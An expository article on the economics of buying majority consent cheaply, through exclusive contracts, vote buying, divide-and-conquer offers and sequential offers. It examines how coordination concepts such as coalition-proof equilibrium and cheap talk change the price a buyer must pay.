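# Buying a majority cheaply when the targets can coordinate

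## How a buyer can win a majority for almost nothing

Many decisions need the consent of only part of a group. A bill passes with a majority of the votes, a corporate raider takes control with enough of the shares, and a monopolist can keep a rival out of a market by tying up enough of the customers. Several economic models show that the price of this consent can fall far below the harm that the decision does to the people who give it. A buyer who needs only some of the group can sometimes win for a trivial sum, even though the group loses more than the buyer gains. Whether this still holds when members can talk, refuse together or sign agreements of their own is a harder question, and the answer depends on how the cheap purchase works.

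The *buyer* pays for consent, and the *targets* are the group members whose consent the buyer wants. (The economics papers call the buyer a principal or an incumbent, and the targets agents, voters or, confusingly, buyers.) An *externality among targets* is the effect of one target's acceptance on the others' payoffs. For instance, a customer who signs an exclusive contract with a monopolist makes it harder for a cheaper rival to enter, which harms customers who didn't sign. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) builds a general model of this effect that includes exclusive contracts and corporate takeovers as special cases. A target is *pivotal* when their decision determines whether the buyer succeeds.

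### A running example

Suppose a buyer needs three of five targets to accept. If the buyer succeeds, it gains 40 and each of the five targets loses 10, whether or not that target accepted. The total loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 40, so the purchase is wasteful. If one person bore all five losses, they would ask for at least 50 and the buyer would offer at most 40, so there would be no deal.

The example comes in two versions, which differ in what happens to a target who accepts when the buyer fails. In the contract version, a target who signs is bound and loses 10 whatever the others do. For example, a customer bound to the monopolist pays the monopoly price even if the rival enters. In the voting version, everyone loses 10 if the measure passes and nobody loses anything if it fails, however they voted. The table shows one target's payoff before any payment from the buyer.

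| | Fewer than two others accept | Exactly two others accept | Three or four others accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract version, accept | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Contract version, refuse | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Voting version, accept | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Voting version, refuse | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The target is pivotal only in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the target loses 10 whatever they choose, so a target who expects that case has no reason to hold out for compensation.

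### The Chicago argument and the reply of 1991

The question first arose in antitrust law, over contracts in which a customer promises to buy from only one seller. In 1956 Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued that a seller could not profitably use such contracts to shut out competitors. According to Hylton (2012), *A Note on Director & Levi (1956)*, their article set out some of the major propositions of what became the Chicago School of antitrust. Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed the argument in the 1970s, and Bork concluded that courts should simply allow the contracts.

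In a numerical example from *Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013), a retailer who can buy at the competitive price of $10 a unit earns a surplus of $450. Under a monopoly price of $25, the surplus falls to $112.50, so the retailer needs a bonus of at least $337.50 to give up the right to buy elsewhere. The monopolist cannot afford that bonus because it earns only $225 from each retailer who signs. The retailer loses more than the monopolist gains because the higher price also prevents some trades, which hurts the retailer without benefiting the monopolist.

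The argument is sound as long as every target is pivotal. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley proved this in *Naked Exclusion* (1991) for a market in which a rival would enter if even one customer refused the deal, so each customer could insist on full compensation. The same is true in the running example if the buyer needs all five targets. Each asks for 10, and the buyer will not pay 50 for something worth 40.

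Rasmusen and his co-authors then changed one assumption, so that the rival must serve at least 15 of 100 customers to cover its costs efficiently. The monopolist now needs only 86 signatures to keep the rival out, and one customer's refusal no longer determines whether the rival enters. Customers who expect the others to sign also expect no rival to appear, so they lose nothing by signing. In the later version with retailers, a bonus of $1 is enough to get them to sign. If all the others sign, a retailer who also signs ends up with $113.50, while one who refuses still buys from the monopolist and ends up with $112.50.

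In Segal's general model, when the buyer pays each target just enough to make accepting as good as refusing, the buyer's profit equals everyone's total surplus minus the sum of what each target would get by refusing. In the running example, if all five accept, the total surplus is 40 − 50 = −10. A target who refuses alone still gets −10, so the five refusal payoffs add up to −50. The buyer's profit is −10 − (−50) = 40, so the buyer keeps the whole value of success and pays nothing. The buyer profits from anything that makes refusing worse, and each acceptance makes refusing worse for the other targets.

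It is unclear how often firms have done this. In a reply to critics, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) conceded that the facts of the three Supreme Court cases most relevant to exclusive dealing violate the assumptions of their theory, which had not yet been tested empirically.

### Four routes to a low price

The simplest route is *miscoordination*, in which targets accept because each expects the others to, although all would be better off if all refused. Suppose the buyer in the contract version offers each target 0.01. A target who expects the other four to sign compares −9.99 with −10 and signs. If all five reason this way, the buyer pays 0.05 in total. But a target who expects the other four to refuse compares −9.99 with 0 and refuses, so universal refusal is just as stable. In the voting version, even a tiny payment breaks universal refusal, because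 a single yes vote earns the money without changing the outcome. A failed vote can still be stable there if two targets accept and the other three, each of them pivotal, refuse. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, analyzed a very similar example, with five legislators, three votes needed, and a statute that costs each legislator 10 if it passes. Voting yes on a statute that fails costs a legislator 5. A lobbyist who values the statute at 14 would not pay three bribes of 5, which total 15, and an autocrat who bore the whole cost of 50 would turn the lobbyist away. The legislature may still pass the statute for a token bribe if each member expects the others to vote yes.

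Which expectation wins depends on circumstances, and the buyer can influence it. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley noted in 1991 that a seller can make sudden offers that expire before customers have time to confer, and that customers may take the offer itself as a sign that the plan will work, since the seller would otherwise have no reason to make it. Habit also favours an established firm. They added that exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily. Rasmusen and Ramseyer used the same logic to explain the "Tullock paradox", the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that political favours sell for far less than they are worth. In one of their examples, a New York congressman manipulated the federal government to save a Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida vacations worth $3,000. Such cases fit the model, but they also fit other explanations that Rasmusen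 and Ramseyer list, including competition between legislators and the risk that a legislature will later go back on the deal.

A buyer who does not want to depend on expectations can make *discriminatory offers*, which give different targets different terms. Suppose the buyer offers three targets slightly more than 10 each and the remaining two nothing. Each of the three now does better by accepting, whatever the others do, in both versions of the example. With this strategy, called *divide and conquer*, the buyer spends a little over 30 and keeps almost 10, while the other two targets lose 10 each without compensation. The buyer pays more than "almost nothing", but much less than the 50 that the group loses, and profits from a deal that a single owner would have refused. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, treats the buyer's power to discriminate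 separately from the power to steer targets towards the outcome that the buyer prefers, and the two powers have different effects here. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, extends the method to targets that differ from one another. The buyer ranks them and makes offers that the first will accept regardless, the next will accept given that the first does, and so on.

The 1991 paper further argued that the seller can offer nothing at all, because every customer knows it could afford to pay enough of them in full and therefore expects exclusion to succeed. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow when the seller makes all its offers at once. If it offers nothing, a customer who expects the others to refuse will refuse too, and by then it is too late for the seller to pay. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected the 1991 analysis and worked out what such a seller must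 pay.

The step is much more convincing when the buyer approaches the targets one at a time and each decides publicly and for good. The reasoning works backwards. If the first two targets have refused, the buyer needs all of the remaining three, so each of them can demand 10, and the buyer will pay 30 to gain 40. If only the first has refused, the second knows that the buyer will succeed even if it refuses too, and that it would then lose 10 with no payment. The second target therefore accepts 0.01, and the first, foreseeing this, does the same. The third also accepts 0.01, because if it refused, the buyer would need only one of the two targets left. The buyer gets three acceptances for 0.03 and never has to make the large payments, because everyone can see that the buyer would make them if necessary.

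This route can work even if the buyer can't afford to compensate the required number of targets. In an example from the 1991 paper, a seller needs signatures from 90 of 100 customers, each of whom loses 14, and success brings the seller 10 per customer. Paying 90 customers in full would cost 1,260 for a return of 1,000. But once 70 have signed, the seller would pay the last 20 in full, spending 280 to earn 300 from the remaining 30. Customers in the middle of the queue can foresee this, so they sign for nothing, and by the same backward reasoning so do the first 70. This requires a buyer who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the targets can bargain, one whose signature has become essential might demand most of the buyer's profit.

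The remaining route uses *payments that depend on being decisive*. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, illustrates it with a property developer and three neighbours who vote on whether to sell her a green space on terrible terms. She promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive. In the voting version of the running example, the buyer would promise each target 0.01 for accepting and a further 10 if exactly two others accept. If fewer than two others accept, the measure fails anyway and accepting earns 0.01. If exactly two others accept, accepting makes the measure pass, but the 10 covers the loss and the target is still 0.01 ahead. If three or four others accept, the target bears the loss either way and accepting again earns 0.01. Accepting is better in every case, so all five accept. No single acceptance is then decisive, so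 the buyer never owes the 10 to anyone and pays only 0.05 in total.

In the contract version the buyer has to promise more, because signing costs a target 10 even when the buyer fails. Promising to pay 10 whenever fewer than three others sign has the same effect, at the same final cost. In both versions the targets must believe that the buyer would pay, and the buyer must be able to see how the targets acted. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007), the published version, describes the ability to reward decisive votes differently as a key condition. If a payment can depend only on the target's own vote, a developer who wants to be sure of winning must compensate two of the three neighbours in full. In the running example the buyer would have to pay 30, as with discriminatory offers. The scheme also fails under a unanimity rule, because every yes vote is then decisive and the buyer must pay everything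 promised.

A buyer can also save money by offering bribes to more voters than the proposal needs to pass. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, found that the cheapest way to guarantee that a proposal passes is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority. Each voter accepts because he expects the proposal to pass regardless of his vote.

### What talking would change

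Of the four routes, only miscoordination requires the targets to fail at coordinating. If the five can talk before they answer, and each believes the others' assurances, a *joint refusal*, in which several targets agree to turn the buyer down, leaves them all better off than signing for a penny. In the contract version, none of them then has a reason to sign anyway.

Talking to one another helps the targets much less against the buyer's other methods. A target offered slightly more than 10 gains by accepting even if the other four have promised to refuse. When the buyer approaches the targets one at a time, an early refusal helps only if the later targets also refuse, and they will have offers that cover their losses in full. When the buyer pays for decisive votes, accepting is the better choice whatever the others do. Dal Bó allowed his voters to communicate and make agreements that nobody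 enforces, and found that this did not help them; they would need enforceable contracts with one another, or repeated dealings.

These results are for particular offers, though. A buyer facing an organised group may have to make different offers and pay more. Whether each method still works, and how much it costs, depends on what the targets can promise one another and which of those promises they would keep.

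## What it means for targets to coordinate

Coordination among targets can range from a shared guess about what the others will do to a contract that penalizes anyone who takes the buyer's money. Game theorists distinguish several grades between these extremes, each defined by a rule for predicting how targets respond to the buyer's offers. The same offers can succeed under one rule and fail under another.

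### One harm and two payments

Two small games show why the grade matters. In both, a buyer makes the same offer to each of two targets. Each target loses 6 if only one accepts, whichever one it is, and 10 if both accept. The games differ only in the payment to each target who accepts, which is 5 in one game and 8 in the other. The table shows one target's payoff, including any payment.

| | The other refuses | The other accepts |
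|---|---|---|
| Payment of 5, accept | −1 | −5 |
| Payment of 5, refuse | 0 | −6 |
| Payment of 8, accept | 2 | −2 |
| Payment of 8, refuse | 0 | −6 |

With a payment of 5, a target does best by matching the other's choice, so the targets are in a *coordination game*. With a payment of 8, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, because accepting is better for each target whatever the other does, but each gets −2 if both accept and 0 if both refuse.

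### From no coordination to binding agreement

The weakest assumption is that targets don't coordinate at all. The predicted outcome is then a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no target can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. With a payment of 5, joint acceptance and joint refusal are both Nash equilibria, and the definition gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. There is also a third, in which each target decides by tossing a coin. With a payment of 8, joint acceptance is the only Nash equilibrium.

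If the targets can talk, they may settle on the equilibrium they all prefer. With a payment of 5, that means both refuse. With a payment of 8, there is only one equilibrium, so they have nothing to choose between. Economists sometimes use this kind of talk to explain why people reach a Nash equilibrium at all, which is a different claim from saying that they reach a good one. Jamison's *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* separates the two claims with a model of unlimited preliminary talk.

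Robert Aumann introduced a demanding standard, the *strong equilibrium*, in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same. Joint refusal is a strong equilibrium when the payment is 5. When the payment is 8, there is no strong equilibrium, because if both targets were accepting, they would switch together to refusing, and if both were refusing, either one alone would accept to collect the money.

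In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) use a prisoner's dilemma to argue that the strong equilibrium is too demanding. A pact to cooperate should not count against the prediction that both players defect, because either player would break the pact. The *coalition-proof equilibrium* is less demanding because only group plans that the members would carry out count against it.

Under a *binding agreement*, penalties, the law or some other means of enforcement hold the members to their promises. In the game with a payment of 8, a penalty of slightly more than 2 for accepting removes the gain from breaking a pact to refuse.

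| How the targets coordinate | Payment of 5 | Payment of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (Nash equilibrium) | Both accept, both refuse, or each tosses a coin | Both accept |
| They pick the equilibrium all prefer | Both refuse | Both accept |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Both refuse | Both accept |
| Strong equilibrium | Both refuse | No prediction |
| Binding agreement | Both refuse | Both refuse |

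### The definition of coalition-proofness

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) introduced this equilibrium concept for situations in which players can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments, so any meaningful agreement must be self-enforcing. No player can gain by departing alone from a Nash equilibrium, but a group may still be able to arrange a plausible departure that benefits all its members.

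The definition is recursive because the test for a group uses the results of the same test for smaller groups. Let G be a game among a set N of players, and let s be a plan that assigns each player a strategy. Player i's payoff under s is uᵢ(s). For a group K within N, s(K) is the part of the plan for K's members, and G(K, s) is the game among them when everyone outside K follows s.

1. If N has only one player i, then s is coalition-proof when uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(t) for every alternative plan t.
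2. If N has more than one player, then s is *self-enforcing* when, for every non-empty group K smaller than N, s(K) is coalition-proof in G(K, s).
3. A self-enforcing plan s is coalition-proof when no other self-enforcing plan t gives uᵢ(t) > uᵢ(s) for every player i in N.

In a two-target game the only smaller groups are individuals, so the self-enforcing plans are the Nash equilibria. With a payment of 5, joint refusal, joint acceptance and the coin toss are all self-enforcing. They give each target 0, −5 and −3 respectively, so only joint refusal is coalition-proof. With a payment of 8, joint refusal is not self-enforcing because a target who expects the other to refuse gains 2 by accepting. Joint acceptance is then coalition-proof, although both targets would be better off if both refused.

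Talk alone helps targets only when refusing is a best reply to the others' refusal. Here, that is true when the payment is below 6, the cost of a single acceptance, and talk can then move the targets from joint acceptance to joint refusal. When the payment is above 6, each target can promise to refuse, but each will break the promise.

Moreno and Wooders give an equivalent definition that is easier to apply to larger groups. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of players, including all of them together, has a self-enforcing departure that makes every member of the group better off. A departure by one player is always self-enforcing. A departure by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing departure that makes all of the smaller group's members better off.

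### What a third target adds

With three targets, coalition-proofness can differ from choosing the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Suppose a buyer needs two of the three to accept, and each target loses 10 if the buyer succeeds. The buyer promises to split 24 equally among those who accept, but pays only if it succeeds. A target who accepts alone gets nothing and loses 1 for the effort.

If all three targets refuse, each gets 0. If all three accept, each collects 8 but ends up with a net loss of 2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, since a lone accepter would lose 1 and a lone refuser would lose 10, and all three targets prefer joint refusal. But joint refusal is not coalition-proof. Two targets can privately agree to accept and collect 12 each, for a net gain of 2, and neither then wants to back out because the buyer would fail and the payment would disappear.

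Joint acceptance is coalition-proof here. If all three targets agree to refuse, two of them will break the agreement together. If only two agree to refuse while the third accepts, either of the two can gain by accepting. The targets' ability to talk in pairs therefore helps the buyer, who spends 24 on a project that costs them 30.

### Games with stages

When targets answer in turn, a plan also includes promises about what they will do later. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston defined a *perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium* for such games, by recursion over both the number of players and the number of stages. With one player and one stage, the player maximizes their payoff. For a larger game, assume that the concept already applies to every game with fewer players and no more stages, or fewer stages and no more players. A plan s is then *perfectly self-enforcing* if it meets two conditions:

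- for every non-empty group K smaller than N, s(K) is perfectly coalition-proof in G(K, s);
- in every proper subgame, meaning what remains of the game after some publicly known sequence of moves, the rest of the plan is perfectly coalition-proof.

A perfectly self-enforcing plan is perfectly coalition-proof if no other perfectly self-enforcing plan gives every player more.

The condition on subgames means that the targets can reconsider at each stage, so a promise about a later stage counts only if the targets would still keep it then. If the two targets in the small games answer in turn, the second target's promise to refuse after a refusal is credible when the payment is 5 but not when it is 8, because the second target would then take the money. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the one-stage and multi-stage concepts to several economic problems,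 including how established firms in an oligopoly deter entry and how players cooperate in games of limited length.

### Games with no coalition-proof outcome

A serious weakness of coalition-proof equilibrium is that some games have none. Moreno and Wooders illustrate this with a version of matching pennies in which players 1 and 2 are allies against player 3. All three choose heads or tails. If all the choices match, the allies win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise the allies lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. In one Nash equilibrium the allies both choose heads and player 3 chooses tails, but the allies can then switch to tails together and win. In another, each player independently chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and the allies lose half a penny each on average. They would break even on average if they both chose heads. In every Nash equilibrium of this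 game, the allies can do better by changing their choices together.

However, this game does have a sensible agreement, in which the two allies follow the same coin toss and player 3 randomizes separately. Everyone then gets zero on average, and no group can do better. Game theorists call such a plan a *correlated strategy*, and Moreno and Wooders argue that people who can talk will be able to use one. In the voting version of the running example, the measure still fails if two of the five targets take the buyer's penny, so the targets might draw lots to decide which two do.

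Allowing correlated strategies can also overturn agreements that were coalition-proof without them. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If one firm enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both enter, each loses 2, and if both stay out, neither gains or loses. In one coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, each firm enters with probability 1/2 and loses 1/2 on average. The firms can reduce this average loss to 5/16 by first announcing their intentions and then following the announcements whenever they are compatible.

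Correlation doesn't always restore existence. In another three-player game, which Moreno and Wooders take from Einy and Peleg, the players have at most 5 to share. In any correlated equilibrium, the worst-off player gets at most 5/3 and can join one of the others in a plan that gives the two of them 2 and 3 for certain. Neither partner wants to leave that plan, so a pair can upset any agreement among the three.

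Moreno and Wooders give one condition under which these problems don't arise. Suppose we repeatedly remove any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. If one of the remaining outcomes is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof. Both two-target games satisfy this condition. With a payment of 8, only joint acceptance remains. With a payment of 5, every outcome remains, and joint refusal is best for both targets.

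Milgrom and Roberts, in *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, found conditions that suit the buyer's problem well. *Strategic complementarity* here means that one target's acceptance makes accepting more attractive to the others. If acceptances also harm the other targets, their result implies that only the equilibrium with the fewest acceptances is "strongly" coalition-proof. The result covers the contract version of the running example but not the voting version, where a target has more reason to refuse when exactly two others accept than when none do. It also doesn't cover the pot of 24, because a target who accepts wants one other to join but not two. *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) also deals with correlated choices.

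### Targets left out of a side deal

Another objection is that the definition lets only members of the departing group depart further and assumes that everyone else stays put. In the game with the pot of 24, two targets who make a side deal count on the third to keep refusing. But the third loses 10 by refusing and would lose only 2 by accepting. If the third accepts, the pot splits three ways and the pair also lose 2 each, which is worse for them than joint refusal, so a pair who foresaw this would not have made the deal.

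Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the third target knows. If all three answer simultaneously and the deal is secret, the third cannot react, and the definition gives a reasonable prediction. In Moreno and Wooders's account, players plan first and do not communicate again before acting. If the third target learns of the deal in time to react, the case for joint refusal is much stronger than coalition-proofness implies. The objection matters less in games that meet the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts. In those games, a single member would abandon any plan that would make a departing group better off, so the outsiders' response never matters.

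### Whether targets believe one another

Everything so far assumes that targets who agree to refuse will believe one another. Aumann questioned this in 1990 with a two-player game that Charness (2000) later tested in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Each player chooses A or B. They get 9 each if both choose B and 7 each if both choose A. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 8 and the one who chose B gets nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. But a player who intends to choose A still wants the other to choose B, because choosing A then yields 8 instead of 7. Sincere and insincere players would therefore both say "B", so Aumann concluded that an agreement to play B conveys no information.

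The small game with a payment of 5 has the same feature. A target who secretly intends to accept gets −1 if the other refuses and −5 if the other accepts, so a target has reason to promise refusal whether or not it means to refuse. This problem is probably common when a buyer is purchasing consent, because acceptances harm other targets. It doesn't arise in the contract version of the running example, where a target who signs loses 10 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them.

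Joseph Farrell replied in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if people choose their action before their message, but that the matter is less clear if they speak first. Schlag and Vida (2015) also model talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that talk without penalties is worthless and the view that it always leads to efficient outcomes. They acknowledge that there is always an equilibrium in which everyone treats messages as meaningless, but consider it absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. In Aumann's game, a speaker who promises to play B has a reason to do so if the listener believes the promise, and Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would work there.

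Charness's experiment largely supported them. Students in Barcelona played in pairs. One student sent the other a written message about what they intended to play, and then both chose. After a message of "B", both played B in 282 of 315 cases, or 89.5%. Without messages, both played B in only 13% to 21% of cases, depending on the payoffs. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction. Charness also reports a less encouraging experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which both players sent messages. Players announced B 81% of the time but played it only 42%, compared with 19% without messages.

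The doubt therefore has some merit, but it doesn't justify assuming that talk is useless. Cooperation was much rarer in Charness's control treatment, a prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of messages promised cooperation but only 10% of choices were cooperative. This matches the difference between the two small games, where a promise to refuse can hold when the payment is 5 but not when it is 8.

Targets may need only a limited means of communication to coordinate. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) describes how firms in the 1997 US auctions of regional spectrum licences used the last digits of their bids to reveal the regions they preferred. It also points out that games with preliminary talk still have equilibria in which players often miscoordinate.

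### The buyer's worst case

A cautious buyer might ignore what targets would agree on and prepare for the worst. Economists who study *unique implementation* look for the cheapest offers that leave the buyer's preferred outcome as the only Nash equilibrium. This is equivalent to assuming that, if there are several equilibria, the targets will play the one worst for the buyer.

In an example from *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024), two agents each decide whether to act for a principal. An agent who acts loses 1 if the other also acts and 2 if the other doesn't. An agent who doesn't act loses nothing. If the principal pays each agent 1 to act, both acting is an equilibrium, but so is neither acting. To rule out the second equilibrium, the principal pays one agent 2, which is enough for that agent to act whatever the other does, and pays the other 1. This raises the total cost from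 2 to 3.

The answer in this example is different under coalition-proofness. If the principal pays each agent slightly more than 1, both prefer acting together to doing nothing. Agents who can talk will then both act, so the principal doesn't need to make the extra payment that the worst-case test requires. That test guards against agents staying stuck in an outcome that none of them wants.

Buying consent is different when acceptances harm other targets. With a payment of 5 in the small game, joint refusal is the worst equilibrium for the buyer and the best for the targets, so the worst-case test and the coalition-proofness test give the same result. This is true in general under the conditions of Milgrom and Roberts, but the results can differ elsewhere. With the pot of 24, the offer fails the worst-case test because joint refusal is a Nash equilibrium, but it passes the coalition-proofness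 test because two targets would make a side deal to break the refusal. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so making acceptance the only Nash equilibrium also rules out a self-enforcing refusal. A buyer who prepares only for self-enforcing refusals may be able to pay less.

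## Offers to everyone at once: the price of overcoming joint refusal

If the targets can talk and will carry out any joint refusal that is self-enforcing, a buyer who makes all its offers at once must ensure that no such refusal is available to them. In a 2000 comment on the original exclusion paper, Segal and Whinston worked out what this costs.

In their model, a monopolist needs exclusive contracts with N\* of its N customers to keep a rival out. The monopolist is the buyer of consent and the customers are the targets. If the buyer succeeds, it earns a profit of π per target and each target loses x\*. As in the Chicago argument, x\* is larger than π because the monopoly price also prevents some trades. A target who signs loses x\* whatever the others do. A target who refuses loses x\* if at least N\* others sign, and otherwise loses nothing. The offers are public, and each target's payment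 depends only on its own decision.

The contract version of the running example fits this model, with N = 5, N\* = 3, x\* = 10 and π = 8, so success is worth Nπ = 40. (In Segal and Whinston's model the buyer also earns π from a signed target when the rival enters. This makes no difference below, because a target who expects the rival to enter will not sign for less than x\*.)

### Why equal offers fail

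Suppose the buyer must offer every target the same payment, x. If x is below x\*, the targets can defeat the offer:

1. A target who signs ends up with x − x\*, which is negative. A target who refuses ends up with 0 if the buyer fails and −x\* if it succeeds. Nobody can do better than 0.
2. If all the targets refuse, the buyer fails and everyone gets 0. No target or group of targets can gain by going back to the buyer, so the joint refusal is self-enforcing.
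3. If the buyer succeeds, everyone ends up below 0, whether or not they signed. They would all prefer the joint refusal, so the buyer's success is not coalition-proof.

If x is above x\*, every target signs, and the buyer pays more than Nx\* for something worth only Nπ. At exactly x\*, the buyer must still pay all N targets to succeed, because any target that didn't sign would lose x\* and could avoid the loss by signing. An equal offer high enough to overcome a joint refusal is therefore not worth making.

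Targets who cannot coordinate may still sign for a tiny equal payment whenever the buyer needs fewer than all N signatures.

### What different offers cost

A buyer who can make different offers to different targets can divide and conquer by paying N\* targets slightly more than x\* each and the rest nothing. An agreement to refuse will not stop those N\* targets from accepting. The buyer pays slightly more than N\*x\* in total and earns Nπ.

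No cheaper set of offers works against coordinated targets, because the buyer must offer at least x\* to at least N\* of them to rule out a joint refusal. If fewer than N\* targets have such an offer, all the others can refuse together, leaving the buyer with too few signatures. Each refuser then gets 0, which is more than they would get by signing for less than x\* and more than they would get if the buyer succeeded. They therefore have no reason to break the agreement, alone or in groups.

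When the targets can coordinate, the buyer can succeed at a profit only if Nπ exceeds N\*x\*. In the running example, the price is close to 0 if each target signs because it expects the others to. It is 30 if the targets coordinate and the buyer can make different offers, and 50 if they coordinate and the offers must be equal. The buyer values success at 40, so it goes ahead in the first two cases and gives up in the third.

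When Nπ exceeds N\*x\*, the buyer succeeds whether or not the targets coordinate. It can always pay N\* targets in full, so it will never make offers that it expects to fail. Coordination only raises the price, because uncoordinated targets may accept less than N\*x\*. In their reply, Rasmusen and colleagues thanked Segal and Whinston for improving the analysis and said it confirmed their main conclusions.

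The voting version of the running example leads to the same prices. If the buyer offers everyone 9, the five targets can agree that two will accept and three will refuse. Each refuser would get 9 − 10 = −1 by accepting, so the agreement holds. The buyer again has to offer at least 10 to three targets, or to all five if the offers must be equal.

### How many signatures coordination can block

In the 1991 paper's example of 100 customers, with π = 10 and x\* = 14, exclusion is worth 1,000 to the seller and costs the customers 1,400. The table shows how the outcome depends on the number of signatures the seller needs, if the customers coordinate and the seller can make different offers.

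| Signatures needed | Price | Seller's profit | Customers left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 714 | 286 | 49 |
| 71 | 994 | 6 | 29 |
| 72 | 1,008 | No deal | – |
| 90 | 1,260 | No deal | – |

Customers can block the seller by coordinating if it needs 72 or more signatures, but not if it needs 71. Even at 71, customers as a group do much better than if they had signed for a penny, because they receive 994 in total. All of that goes to the 71 who sign, and the other 29 each lose 14 without compensation.

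The buyer can afford to win over targets who coordinate if the share of signatures it needs, N\*/N, is below π/x\*, the ratio of its gain to the group's loss. In a large group where a bare majority is enough, the gain only has to be slightly more than half the loss. In the retailer example from the Chicago argument, the monopolist gained $225 from each retailer and each retailer lost $337.50, a ratio of two-thirds. The ratio is always two-thirds when demand is a straight line and the competitive price equals the monopolist's cost. If the monopolist needed 86 of 100 such retailers, it would have to pay $29,025 to earn $22,500, so retailers who could coordinate would stop it.

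The number of signatures needed to exclude a rival depends on how strongly the customers compete with one another. Fumagalli and Motta argue that the exclusion results hold only when this competition is weak. If the customers are shops in fierce competition, a shop that doesn't sign can buy from the cheaper rival and take sales from the shops that did. Its orders alone may then be large enough for the rival to enter. In that case every shop is pivotal, as in the Chicago argument, and none will sign.

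### The coordinated price in general

In many settings, the harm grows with each acceptance instead of occurring all at once at a threshold. The same reasoning applies there and gives the *coordinated price*, the least the buyer must pay in total when the targets can agree on any self-enforcing joint refusal.

When m targets refuse together while the rest sign, their refusal will hold if each of them gets more as one of m refusers than from its own offer. The buyer must therefore ensure that, for every m from 1 to N, every group of m targets has at least one member that prefers its offer.

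Let r(m) be the payment that makes a target indifferent between signing and refusing when exactly m − 1 others refuse. If m targets had offers below r(m), they could refuse together, so at most m − 1 targets may have offers that low. One target must therefore get at least r(N), two must get at least r(N − 1), and so on, down to r(1) for all of them. When refusing becomes more attractive as more targets refuse, the cheapest solution is to give one target r(N), another r(N − 1), and so on down to r(1). The coordinated price is then

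r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N).

Offers slightly above these amounts are enough. The target with the highest offer signs even if everyone else refuses. The next target knows this and signs even if all the remaining targets refuse, and so on down to the last.

In Segal and Whinston's model, a group of N − N\* or fewer refusers cannot stop the buyer, because at least N\* others have still signed. Refusing saves such a group nothing, so r(m) = 0. A larger group does stop the buyer, so refusing leaves each member with 0 instead of −x\*, and r(m) = x\*. There are N\* of these larger group sizes, so the sum of r(m) over all group sizes is N\*x\*.

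The table compares the running example with a variant in which harm builds up gradually. Signing still costs a target 10 in the variant, but a target who refuses loses 2.5 for each other target who signs.

| Number refusing together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment needed, running example | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Payment needed, gradual harm | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 25 |

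In the variant, all five targets sign and together lose 50 before payment, but the buyer pays them 25 in total. If the offers had to be equal, coordinated targets would hold out for 10 each, or 50 in total. Without coordination, each might sign for 0, the smallest amount in the row.

The two-target game with a payment of 5, described earlier, shows how much the division of the money matters. Each target loses 6 if one accepts and 10 if both do. A target therefore needs 6 to accept when the other refuses and 4 to accept when the other accepts, so the coordinated price is 10. If the buyer offers 5 to each, joint refusal is stable. If the buyer instead offers slightly more than 6 to one and slightly more than 4 to the other, both accept, for a total only slightly more than 10.

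Halac derives the same ladder of payments for a buyer who plans for the worst equilibrium. Whenever each acceptance makes the others more willing to accept, the cheapest scheme pays identical people different amounts. Exclusive dealing is one of Halac's examples. When acceptances make the others less willing, planning for the worst equilibrium costs the buyer nothing extra. In *Contracts and Externalities*, Genicot and Ray (2003) also find a phase in which the buyer makes simultaneous offers on good but varying terms, although the buyer can then make worse offers one at a time.

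### How well the targets must coordinate

The coordinated price assumes that the targets will find the best refusal available to them and stick to it. A result of Chan's implies that a buyer may have to pay just as much when the targets are much less capable.

Chan studies games in which one number, the *potential*, captures everyone's incentives. When a target changes its decision, its payoff changes by the change in the potential times a fixed number, the target's *weight*. In the contract version of the running example, all the weights can be set to 1. Before any payments, the potential is 0 when nobody signs, falls by 10 with each of the first three signatures, and stays at −30 after that. Each payment that a target accepts raises the potential by the amount paid.

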